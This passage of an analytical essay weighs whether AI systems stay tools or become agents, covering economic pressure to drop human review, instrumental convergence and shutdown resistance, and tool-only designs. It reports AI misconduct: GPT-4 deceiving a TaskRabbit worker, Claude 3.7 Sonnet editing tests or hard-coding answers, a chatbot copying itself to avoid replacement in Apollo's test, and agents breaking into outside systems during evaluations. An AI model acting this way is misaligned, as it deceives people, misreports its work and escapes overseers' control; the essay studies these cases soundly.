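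Branwen also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer questions, so it can match the tool when acting doesn't help and do better when it does. Branwen notes that this requires the agent to have enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and a long enough future for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the downsides.

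Those conditions are easy to meet in Go, where a lost game wastes a little electricity, but hard to meet in medicine, where a failed experiment can injure someone. The proof also applies only to the score the agent is trying to raise. An agent has more ways to raise that score than a tool does, and some of them may do damage that the score doesn't measure. A user may therefore be better off with the best tool, even if the best agent always scores at least as well.

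Most of the examples also allow a person to make the final decision. A system could choose its own training data, search a library and run thousands of simulations, then give a report to a person who decides what to do. It would work like an agent internally but would still be a tool. The argument about learning counts against human approval only where the system has to act on the world to get information, as with laboratory experiments or test trades. Even then, a person could approve a batch of experiments at once.

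### How much of the thinking prediction does

In a reply to Branwen's essay, computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that it overlooks where most of an AI system's intelligence comes from. He accepts that developers can build agents, that agents are useful, and that using only tools would sacrifice some economic benefits. But he argues that models like GPT-3.5 get most of their ability from learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. He calls this predictor an "intelligence forklift" and says it took 99.9% of the computation used to build the model. A light "adapter" then turns the predictor into a chatbot or an agent.

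Barak's reason is that training a large model involves trillions of small adjustments, and a system could never make that many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. Text already exists, so a model can learn from it as fast as the computers allow. He therefore expects tools and agents to specialise, with large predictive models doing the intellectual work and agents built on top of them carrying out tasks. Eric Drexler has also argued that specialised systems would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

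Branwen and Barak disagree less than it first appears, because Branwen's essay also describes reinforcement learning as a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. They differ on how much it matters as the final layer of training. Barak's 99.9% figure doesn't resolve this, because a small share of the computation may still make a large difference to what a system can do. The figure also describes an older generation of models, and developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. If Barak is right, keeping AI only a tool is harder, because whoever builds a very capable predictor has already done most of the work of building a very capable agent.

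Research on reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, gives some evidence on both views. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers first trained models to imitate examples of searches and code, then used reinforcement learning so that models could learn by trial and error when to use each tool. One system, ReTool, runs code while solving a mathematics problem. Another, SWE-RL, was trained to edit software and also improved at general reasoning. This is close to what Branwen predicted, although SWE-RL trained on a record of past software changes.

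*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a small experiment with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. After learning from examples, the model ran code less than once per attempt on average. Reinforcement learning raised this to about once. Accuracy rose at the same time, but the experiment doesn't establish that running more code caused the improvement. The paper also suggests that reinforcement learning mainly strengthened lines of reasoning the model could already produce, which fits Barak's view that the ability comes from earlier training.

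There is a strong case for giving models tools of some kind. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) explains that running code lets a model offload calculations it would otherwise have to do in words. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes reasoning in text alone as "inherently limited" for problems that need exact numbers or rigorous checking. But it also reports that adding tools to a model that already reasons well is not straightforward, because training has to change habits that are largely fixed. One of its aims was to avoid making the model worse at working without tools. This is a practical difficulty for the "trivial proof", which treats the ability to act as an extra that can be left unused without any disadvantage.

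In all this work, the models take actions like running a calculation or looking something up. People would rarely want to approve each one, and allowing them doesn't commit anyone to following the model's answer. The research therefore supports giving models more freedom while they think, but it provides little evidence about whether they should be free to act on their conclusions.

### Errors, liability and partial autonomy

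The break-even rule gives different results depending on whose costs it includes. A firm that pays for its system's mistakes has a reason to keep checking. If customers or strangers bear most of the damage, the firm will stop checking sooner than everyone else would want. Liability laws can therefore change how much autonomy is profitable, even if the technology stays the same. A human signature can also be worth paying for even when the check behind it catches few mistakes, because it establishes who is responsible.

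Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when faulty software placed orders by itself. Branwen finds this unsurprising because no profitable firm in that business could involve many people in each decision. That may be true, but the loss nearly destroyed Knight Capital, so it also shows how expensive a missing check can be. The lesson a firm draws depends on how often it expects such failures, and it may have little experience on which to base that estimate.

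Firms can also check only some tasks. If a person in the earlier example checks only the riskiest fifth, the average task takes 5 minutes of AI work and 2 minutes of checking. That is 7 minutes in total, compared with 15 under full checking and 5 under none. The firm gets 80% of the time it would save by dropping all checks and, if most serious mistakes are in the tasks it checks, most of the protection. This works only if the firm can tell in advance which tasks are risky. Simple rules, such as requiring approval for payments above a certain amount, identify some of them but miss dangers that nobody thought of.

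Software can also do some of the checking, as it does for agents' actions at Anthropic. If an automated check catches many of the mistakes a person would have caught, dropping the human check adds less risk. The choice is then between human and automated approval, and agents can outcompete tools without anyone deciding that approval is unnecessary.

A small experiment suggests that partial autonomy can sometimes do better than full autonomy, even leaving aside the harm errors cause. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using a coding agent on 33 real problems in software they had worked on before, about half of which they solved. Developers who worked through a problem with the agent in steps succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole problem at once. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and newer models need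 less help with problems of that size. The advantage of working in steps may since have shrunk, or it may now appear only on harder problems.

### More output with people still approving

People buy both faster tools and autonomous agents to get more done, so higher output alone doesn't show demand for autonomy. Better evidence would be people giving up a check on the system that they could have kept, or choosing a less supervised system when a supervised one is available.

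A 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey gives ambiguous evidence on whether autonomous systems outcompete tools. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers collected from 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents as systems that can autonomously plan and carry out several steps in a workflow, so large companies clearly want more than chatbots. But an agent that meets this definition may still ask for approval before doing anything important, and the adoption figures don't separate such agents from those that act without approval.

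Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before. The question covered all uses of AI, so the answers don't show whether agents are profitable. But if agents already gave companies a decisive advantage, the share would probably have risen as large companies adopted them. One in five respondents also said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

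Tinkoff and colleagues also looked at 92 respondents who reported significant value from AI and at least 5% of earnings from it. Their organisations were 2.7 times as likely as others to be scaling non-coding agents, and were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output. This is only a correlation in a small group, and well-run companies may simply do more of both. Even so, it suggests that companies can use many agents and still keep human checks.

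The evidence from software development is much more detailed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, increased commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. The total increase rose to about 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside a developer, and to about 180% with the further addition of agents that work alone on an assigned task.

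Developers got most of the gain from closely supervised agents, which added 109% to a developer's commits. Agents working alone added 34%, and only 7% for the most active quarter of developers. This partly supports the view that limited autonomy captures most of the benefit, at least with the tools available up to early 2026. The comparison is imperfect because many products can work in both ways, and the researchers had to separate the effects by who authored each commit.

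The gains also shrank as work moved towards a finished product. Supervised agents increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. With all the tools together, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The study has no release figure for agents working alone, because they can't release software. They submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person still has to review and accept.

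Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with further effort, mostly human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. Any value below 1 means that more of one input can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. In this model, even unlimited output from the earlier stage raises the next stage's output by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ is the percentage rise in the next stage's output when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%. This ceiling would be 1.26 if θ were 0.5 and about 2.15 if θ were 0.9.

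The model implies the same kind of ceiling as Amdahl's law, and the same reason to automate the stages people still do. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this pattern, since staff there reported productivity gains far larger than the speed-up in the company's models. But approval isn't the only possible bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in use of them in their first three months. Removing human reviewers would have produced still more apps, but that wouldn't have helped if good ideas or users' time were in short supply. These results show strong demand for speed, but much less demand for removing people from the work.

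### Dropping the human check

The best evidence that speed can lead to autonomy comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. Ten months later the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as before. The researchers' more cautious estimate, which allows for company-wide changes, attributes a gain of about 1.46 times to AI.

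The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it had been, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human review also became more superficial. Reviewers left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Towards the end of the period, the company started sending some changes through automated review and approval.

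The company wanted more output. Nobody there had asked for less human oversight, and the company could have kept its old standard of review by assigning more people to review the work. Under Branwen's argument, we would expect autonomy to spread this way, through many small decisions about saving time.

The company may also have been right by the break-even rule. The share of pull requests that only undid earlier changes did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. They also describe the company as unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on what developers could spend on it. The pressure came partly from the target, which counted completed pull requests and gave no credit for careful review. A company that rewarded staff for finding faults might have kept more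 human checks.

Checking AI's work can also take longer than checking a person's, which gives firms another reason to cut back on human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, although they didn't need more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-written code. The results differ on the number of rounds, but both mean that review can take people more time even as AI does its own part faster.

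Many developers have responded by using AI for the review itself, usually with a person overseeing it but sometimes without. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 39% and 46% of developers, depending on the kind of use, had AI write review comments under human supervision. Between 13% and 23% let it write them autonomously. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of code was leading people to use AI review.

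*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular public software projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. The share that nobody checked must be lower, because maintainers can read a change and accept or reject it without leaving a comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks who reviewed pull requests in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this rate barely changed after coding agents arrived. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it.

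Others reviewed less than 30% of the pull requests from contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once. That rate was far lower than for other contributors. It was already lower in early 2024, at about 50%, before the fleet operators had such agents. So part of the difference reflects who they are and how they already worked, but the rate fell further as they automated more. Most contributors who use AI in these projects still have their work reviewed about as often as before, and the clearest move away from human checks is among the heaviest AI users.

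## Whether goal-pursuit can appear without anyone intending it

A company that stops reviewing its agents' work has at least chosen to run agents. But a developer who meant to build only tools might end up with something else if a system could begin to pursue goals without anyone choosing that. There are four main accounts of how this could happen: a text predictor could imitate the people who wrote its training text, a user could put a predictor in a scaffold, training on long tasks could reward persistence, or a planning tool could recommend a plan that turns it into an agent.

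### Predicting what an agent would write

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote for a purpose, such as to bargain, plan, plead or cover up a mistake. To predict how a negotiator's email continues, a model has to learn something about what the negotiator wants. If someone then asks it to continue such an email, it will produce the negotiator's next move, even if no developer intended it to.

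Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) re-examines a case from safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model sought help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get past a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it answered that it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told this story on television as evidence that AI can manipulate people. According to the transcripts, however, the researchers had instructed the model to hire a human, given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and prompted it when it lost track of the plan. Quanta Magazine explains the lie as a likely continuation of the text, since the internet is full of accounts of the trouble captchas cause visually impaired people.

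This explains where the words came from, but the worker was still deceived. When a model predicts what a deceiver would write and a real person reads the output, that person can be deceived too. But the prompt supplied the aim, and with another prompt the same model would have written as another character. Imitation can therefore produce skilled pursuit of a goal for as long as the text calls for it. This is volition only in the loosest sense of pursuing a goal that someone else gave.

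A scaffold makes the role last by repeatedly prompting the model. Whether the AI then counts as an agent depends on whether an observer considers the scaffold part of it. The model alone answers and stops, but the model and scaffold together may work towards a goal for hours and try again after each failure, even though the model hasn't changed.

Some intent is still involved, because a person writes the scaffold and usually supplies the goal, but that person may not be the developer. A company that sells access to a predictor can't promise that it will stay a tool if customers decide what to connect it to.

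### Training that rewards persistence

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) noted that language models were poor at long projects and didn't seem to want anything. He argued that these were more or less the same fact.

He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about feelings. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

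Long real-world projects run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that switches to a new target at each obstacle won't finish, so training that rewards finishing will favour systems that keep returning to their original target. Soares expects this skill to be general. A system that is very good at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

He adds, while admitting he has even less argument for this, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people came to want good meals, warmth and admiration, and later invented birth control. Something similar could happen to a coding agent. If training rewards it whenever its program passes a set of tests, then aiming to write a working program and aiming to pass the tests earn the same reward until a case arises where a program can pass without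 working. The reward alone doesn't determine which goal the agent learns.

Some preliminary evidence supports the link between persistence and long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) hypothesizes that abilities such as persistence and adaptability underlie reliable autonomous work. It introduces simple tests of these abilities and compares models' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These high correlations are not very surprising, because stronger models tend to do better at most things. Persistence with a puzzle also does not establish that a system would persist against a person who wants it to stop.

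One reviewer of Soares's post suggested three ways to avoid the problem. A system could want to finish its task but want more strongly to act with integrity, developers could train it to persist without betraying people, or people could keep approving the steps of long tasks.

This last suggestion also exposes a gap in the argument. A model can be excellent at answering "How do I reach this goal, given what has just gone wrong?" without itself pursuing the goal. A long project needs someone or something to keep pursuing the goal, but that can be the person who keeps asking the question rather than the model. Keeping a person in that role takes time, though, which brings back the economic pressure to remove them.

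### When the best plan is to become an agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* is about an AI tool that only makes plans. Someone asks it for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. So Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

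The plan could do this indirectly, through a complicated scheme that makes the tool an agent as a side effect or copies its software into one. It could also arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always take its advice.

Suppose a charity asks an AI tool how to prevent the most malaria cases with $2 million. In one plan, staff read a weekly report and order mosquito nets. In another, the tool gets access to the charity's account and orders nets every night. If the tool ranks plans only by cases prevented and money spent, the second plan may rank higher because it responds to outbreaks sooner. The tool would then recommend that it be given access to the account, without any wish for more power.

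A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. Another objection was that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. Armstrong acknowledged that he had described a toy situation and that working out how far it generalises to the real world would be a much longer project.

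His argument holds only if the tool considers plans that involve itself, its score leaves out what people lose by giving up control, and someone then carries out the plan. A tool of Karnofsky's kind displays likely consequences and alternatives, so the charity could see what it was agreeing to and choose the weekly report.

Armstrong also suggests that the tool might conceal this part of its plan, depending on how people have programmed its preferences. Concealment would help only a system that has a preference for people adopting its plan, not one that merely ranks plans. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect a tool to recommend autonomy than to scheme for it. Bad advice may still be enough to lead people to grant autonomy. The firm that He and colleagues studied moved some of its code to automated approval without a superhuman planner's recommendation.

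### Instrumental goals and the coffee robot

Soares's worry about shutdown and Armstrong's about planning both rely on instrumental goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He included drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves.

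In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two claims. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so even a brilliant system might aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful. He thought "drive" was a misleading word for these intermediate goals, since people don't normally have a drive to file their tax returns, but most file them to stay out of trouble.

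Survival is one such goal. An agent that wants something in the future can usually do more to bring it about if it still exists. Keeping its goals is another, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to achieve it. Bostrom thinks this may matter more for software than survival does, since a program can make exact copies of itself. He also allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it.

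The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the simplest form of the argument in a 2019 exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In his example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and it has a button that switches off the human.

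Let the coffee be worth 1 and let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1. The best policy is therefore to press the button whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a fear of death.

The result changes if the reward includes a penalty c for pressing the button. Pressing then gives 1 − c, so the robot presses only if p is greater than c. If p is 0.05 and c is 0.2, it doesn't press the button. So the robot's behavior depends on whether the designers have put the right penalties into the reward. To choose to press the button, the robot must also be able to represent the switch and the button and compare plans that use them. A thermostat has a goal of sorts but doesn't guard its power cable, because it has no model of the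 cable.

Russell's example also assumes that the robot is certain of its objective. In 2019 slides from the Future of Life Institute on his own approach, the robot doesn't know how much its action is worth to the human. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting then has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Waiting is worth 6 if the human knows the true value, because the human will allow a good action and stop a bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, unless it becomes sure that the action is good or thinks the human chooses no better than it does.

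Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the standard argument rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. She said that a person who fetches someone a coffee doesn't try to collect all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. She is right that intelligent beings need not act like the toy robot. But people who fetch coffee also care about other people, their jobs and staying out of prison, which in the model amounts to large penalties for pressing the button. An AI system would resemble them only if its training gave it comparable concerns.

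### Whether someone has to build the drive in

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that survived. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they lack that instinct and can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador also pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent but largely solitary, and whose females don't seek dominance.

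The psychologist Steven Pinker makes much the same case in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" and asks why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he compares the fear of an AI takeover to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

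Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and Pinker's argument both hold that intelligence doesn't supply a final goal, but Bostrom and Pinker disagree about what follows once someone has supplied one. The coffee robot example is an answer to Pinker's question, because the robot would disable a safeguard that kept it from getting the coffee, even without an instinct or a wish to rule anybody. So the claim that drives must be built in is convincing for final goals, but it doesn't refute the argument about instrumental ones.

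LeCun gave better replies in his exchange with Russell. He pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to protect itself, so people can turn it off. This is correct for a short, finite task, but it doesn't protect people who get in the robot's way before the delivery. He also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than goals that designers build in directly. He said designers would include safeguards in the objective, as carmakers include brakes, and a way to add more when something went wrong. If those failed, people could build other AI systems to stop the faulty one.

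Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best policy in any realistic setting, since people would retaliate. He said an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he is trying to avoid. Zador's argument is a reason to think violence is less likely, but the robot would still have an incentive to resist shutdown.

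The most useful disagreement was about Facebook itself. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and gave this as an example of people correcting an objective. Russell said it proved his own point, because a powerful system had been running with the wrong objective. Both are right, since the developers made a mistake that LeCun thought only stupid people would make, and then fixed it. But Facebook's system didn't try to stop them, so the example doesn't show whether people could as easily correct a system that understood what they were doing and had a reason to prevent it.

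Pinker also argues that balancing conflicting goals and understanding what people mean are part of intelligence, so a brilliant AI wouldn't flood a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. Language models have made the claim about understanding more plausible. But by his own distinction between thinking and wanting, a system could understand what people meant without having the goal of doing it. He also relied on AI progress being slow enough for plenty of testing, and in 2018 he knew of no projects to build AGI. Neither point fits an industry in which several companies are trying to automate AI research.

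Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, raised a different objection in Quanta Magazine. He said that a system that truly cared about surviving would need to be organised like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and can fail. What a chatbot writes doesn't affect whether it keeps existing. In his view, a machine that did care would put its own existence before any task, and might decline to work because it was overheating. This may be a good account of caring, and it counts against Geoffrey Hinton's remark that today's AI systems "want to survive like we do". But it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which protects itself without caring about anything. Mitchell herself warned that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

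Yudkowsky and Soares challenge LeCun's comparison with brakes in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they don't write the behaviour that results. They therefore can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, and the same is true of safeguards, which training may or may not instil.

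Yudkowsky and Soares's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic reported in its documentation that the model sometimes got programs to pass tests by returning the expected answers directly instead of solving the general problem, or by changing the tests to match its code. Some users said it hid these shortcuts in other files. Anthropic and its customers wanted the opposite, but training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the GPT-4 captcha story as a case of a model thinking up a plan, but that example is much weaker because the researchers had told the model to hire someone.

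Claude's cheating is evidence that developers' good intentions aren't enough, but it isn't a drive to dominate, and LeCun could fairly reply that people found the fault and could work on it. Pinker and LeCun have the better case about what these systems lack by default, while Yudkowsky and Soares have the better one about how much control developers have over what training produces.

### What the behaviour of models supports

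In July 2025, Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that a chatbot had learned that researchers were going to replace it and had copied itself to another server. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine compared this with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Apollo's researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy in the long term and to achieve this goal "at all cost". They had also told it that nothing else mattered. They then planted a company email saying that the company no longer shared this goal and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.

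The experiment is relevant to instrumental goals, though it doesn't show a survival instinct. The researchers supplied the final goal, and the model inferred that it had to keep running to achieve it. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this inference, but the experiment made it unusually easy. It would be more informative to repeat the scenario with an ordinary instruction and no hint about copying, then compare how often the model tried to preserve itself.

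More recent behaviour needed less prompting. In the summer of 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of outside organisations. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This fits an instrumental goal, because knowing how the scorer works helps an agent score well. It also weakens Quanta Magazine's April 2026 conclusion that people need not fear AI tricking or destroying them to avoid shutdown unless they tell it to, because an agent can exceed its authority without being told to if doing so helps with its task.

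Developers had trained these agents to act and given them tools and assignments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also gone through reinforcement learning. The agents' behaviour therefore supports the account in which training rewards persistence, but it can't show that a pure text predictor would become an agent on its own. It also isn't an example of Armstrong's planning tool, because the agents could already act and didn't need to persuade anyone to let them.

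All these systems are volitional in the loosest sense, since they pursued goals that came from a prompt or an evaluation. Several also got around an obstacle, which is most of the test for that sense.

There is much less evidence of goal-pursuit in the stricter sense, in which a system keeps a goal after its task has ended. The chatbot in Apollo's test doesn't show this, because its instructions gave it the goal and told it to repeat the goal at every step. Claude's cheating comes closer, because it appeared in different users' projects, but it may be a habit rather than the pursuit of a goal. A model that did worse on a new task for the sake of an old one would be better evidence.

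None of these cases shows goal-pursuit in the strongest sense, where an AI has an aim that nobody gave it. Anthropic never wanted Claude to cheat, but its training rewarded passing tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be looking for information about how they were scored. In both cases the behaviour can be traced to something people rewarded or measured, even though nobody wanted the result.

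## Designs for powerful AI that does not act on its own

If rewarding an AI system for success can teach it to cheat, developers could try to build powerful systems that don't pursue success in the world. Karnofsky asked only that a program display its best option instead of carrying it out. Later proposals describe in more detail what such a system would contain, how developers would train it and who would act on its output. Somebody still has to act, because even a perfect drug design can't cure patients until someone makes the drug and gives it to them.

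### Many services in place of one agent

People may not need an agent that can do any job if they have a separate AI service for each job. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A user gives a service a request and any data the job needs, and gets back a result. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. No single service has to be generally intelligent, but the collection is, because it covers most tasks and includes services that develop new services.

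Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes text in one language, produces text in another, and is then finished. A system that knew more history, chemistry and psychology than any person would translate better than one that didn't. But if developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it should use that knowledge only for translating, since any other use would waste computation. Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead a system to act strategically.

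He gives a similar answer to the argument about instrumental goals, which he thinks come mainly from final goals with no set limit in scope or time. By Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent system could just as well work on a small, finite task. But a finite task isn't enough to make a system safe. Russell's coffee robot had one, and it still had a reason to disable the person who might switch it off. The translator is safer mainly because it can only produce text and because its training rewards the translation regardless of what happens to the reader afterwards.

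The most original part of Drexler's proposal is that it separates the services that develop AI from the systems people use. In many stories of runaway AI, by contrast, a single agent rewrites itself to become more intelligent. Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its operating theatres. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear, a second suggests designs, and others build and test the program, monitor it in use and collect complaints from staff. The finished scheduler can't develop AI and doesn't modify itself.

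Recursive self-improvement could still happen in this arrangement. Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually speed up every human task, that includes every task in AI research. Development services would then produce better development services. He expects people to guide application development closely, because a product has to do what its users want. Basic research on algorithms and training methods could run fast with relatively little guidance, since it only produces building blocks for later products.

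As a result, the work that sets the pace of progress gets the least human oversight. Drexler considers this safe because basic research doesn't act on the outside world, but keeping it isolated takes more than deciding not to release a product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the outside world while taking part in a test.

Users of AI services give up the ability to give an AI a broad goal and leave it to work unsupervised. A shop owner who wanted higher profits would have to order a market analysis, choose a pricing plan and approve an advertising campaign. Drexler thinks users lose little by this, and argues that the incentive to build risky self-modifying agents is "remarkably small" if services can do the same work. That may be true of most productive tasks, but some owners would pay to avoid supervising the work. The companies now trying to automate research also see value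 in assignments that last for months.

Drexler's services include self-driving cars and the development of stable agents for particular tasks, so his proposal fits the moderate version of a tool-only future, which allows some agents. More general autonomy could return through the service that coordinates the others. If the shop owner tells a coordinator to run the shop, it can order a market analysis, use the result to order a pricing plan, and then order advertising to suit the prices. Each service stops when it finishes its task, but an agent is now running the shop. Drexler acknowledges that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to develop, and that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging need further study.

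AI has also developed differently from how many readers thought Drexler predicted. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* still agrees with much of his report but criticises it for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. According to the post, the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. A follow-up to the report with the same main title, *Reframing Superintelligence*, applies the services model to large language models.

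The services model can still work when one foundation model powers a translator, a scheduler and a pricing service. But the limits on each service come from its instructions and permissions, which are easier to change than the abilities of a model trained only to translate. Drexler was right that AI research could speed up piece by piece, without one system rewriting itself, but at Anthropic copies of the same general model do much of the work.

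### Scientist AI

A system could also be general without being an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that could learn about any subject but would only explain what it observes and answer questions. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

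The system has two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them. An inference machine takes in a question and uses those theories to estimate the probability of each answer. The user gets the probability along with an explanation, and can ask for more detail about any step. People then decide what to do.

The inference machine should consider several theories rather than rely on the likeliest one. Suppose a new compound kills bacteria, and the world model has two explanations. Theory A, with a probability of 70%, is that the compound attacks the bacterial cell wall, which human cells don't have. Theory B, with a probability of 30%, is that it damages cell membranes of every kind. If the chance of liver damage is 2% under A and 50% under B, the overall risk is

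0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.164, or about 16%.

A system that used only its favourite theory would report a risk of 2%, and the chemists might go ahead.

The same calculation can help people choose experiments. The chemists could test the compound on human membranes in a dish. Suppose the membranes have a 95% chance of surviving if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true. If they survive, the probability of B falls from 30% to about 4%, and the estimated risk of liver damage also falls to about 4%. A system can find good experiments by looking for ones where the theories predict different results. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that scientific discovery doesn't require agents trained by reinforcement learning. This weakens Branwen's argument that a system has to act to learn efficiently, although somebody still has to carry out the experiment.

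Scientist AI would also try to explain human writing instead of continuing it. A language model continues a deceiver's text, as in the GPT-4 captcha case. Given a negotiator's email, Scientist AI might estimate a 40% chance that the writer was bluffing about having another offer.

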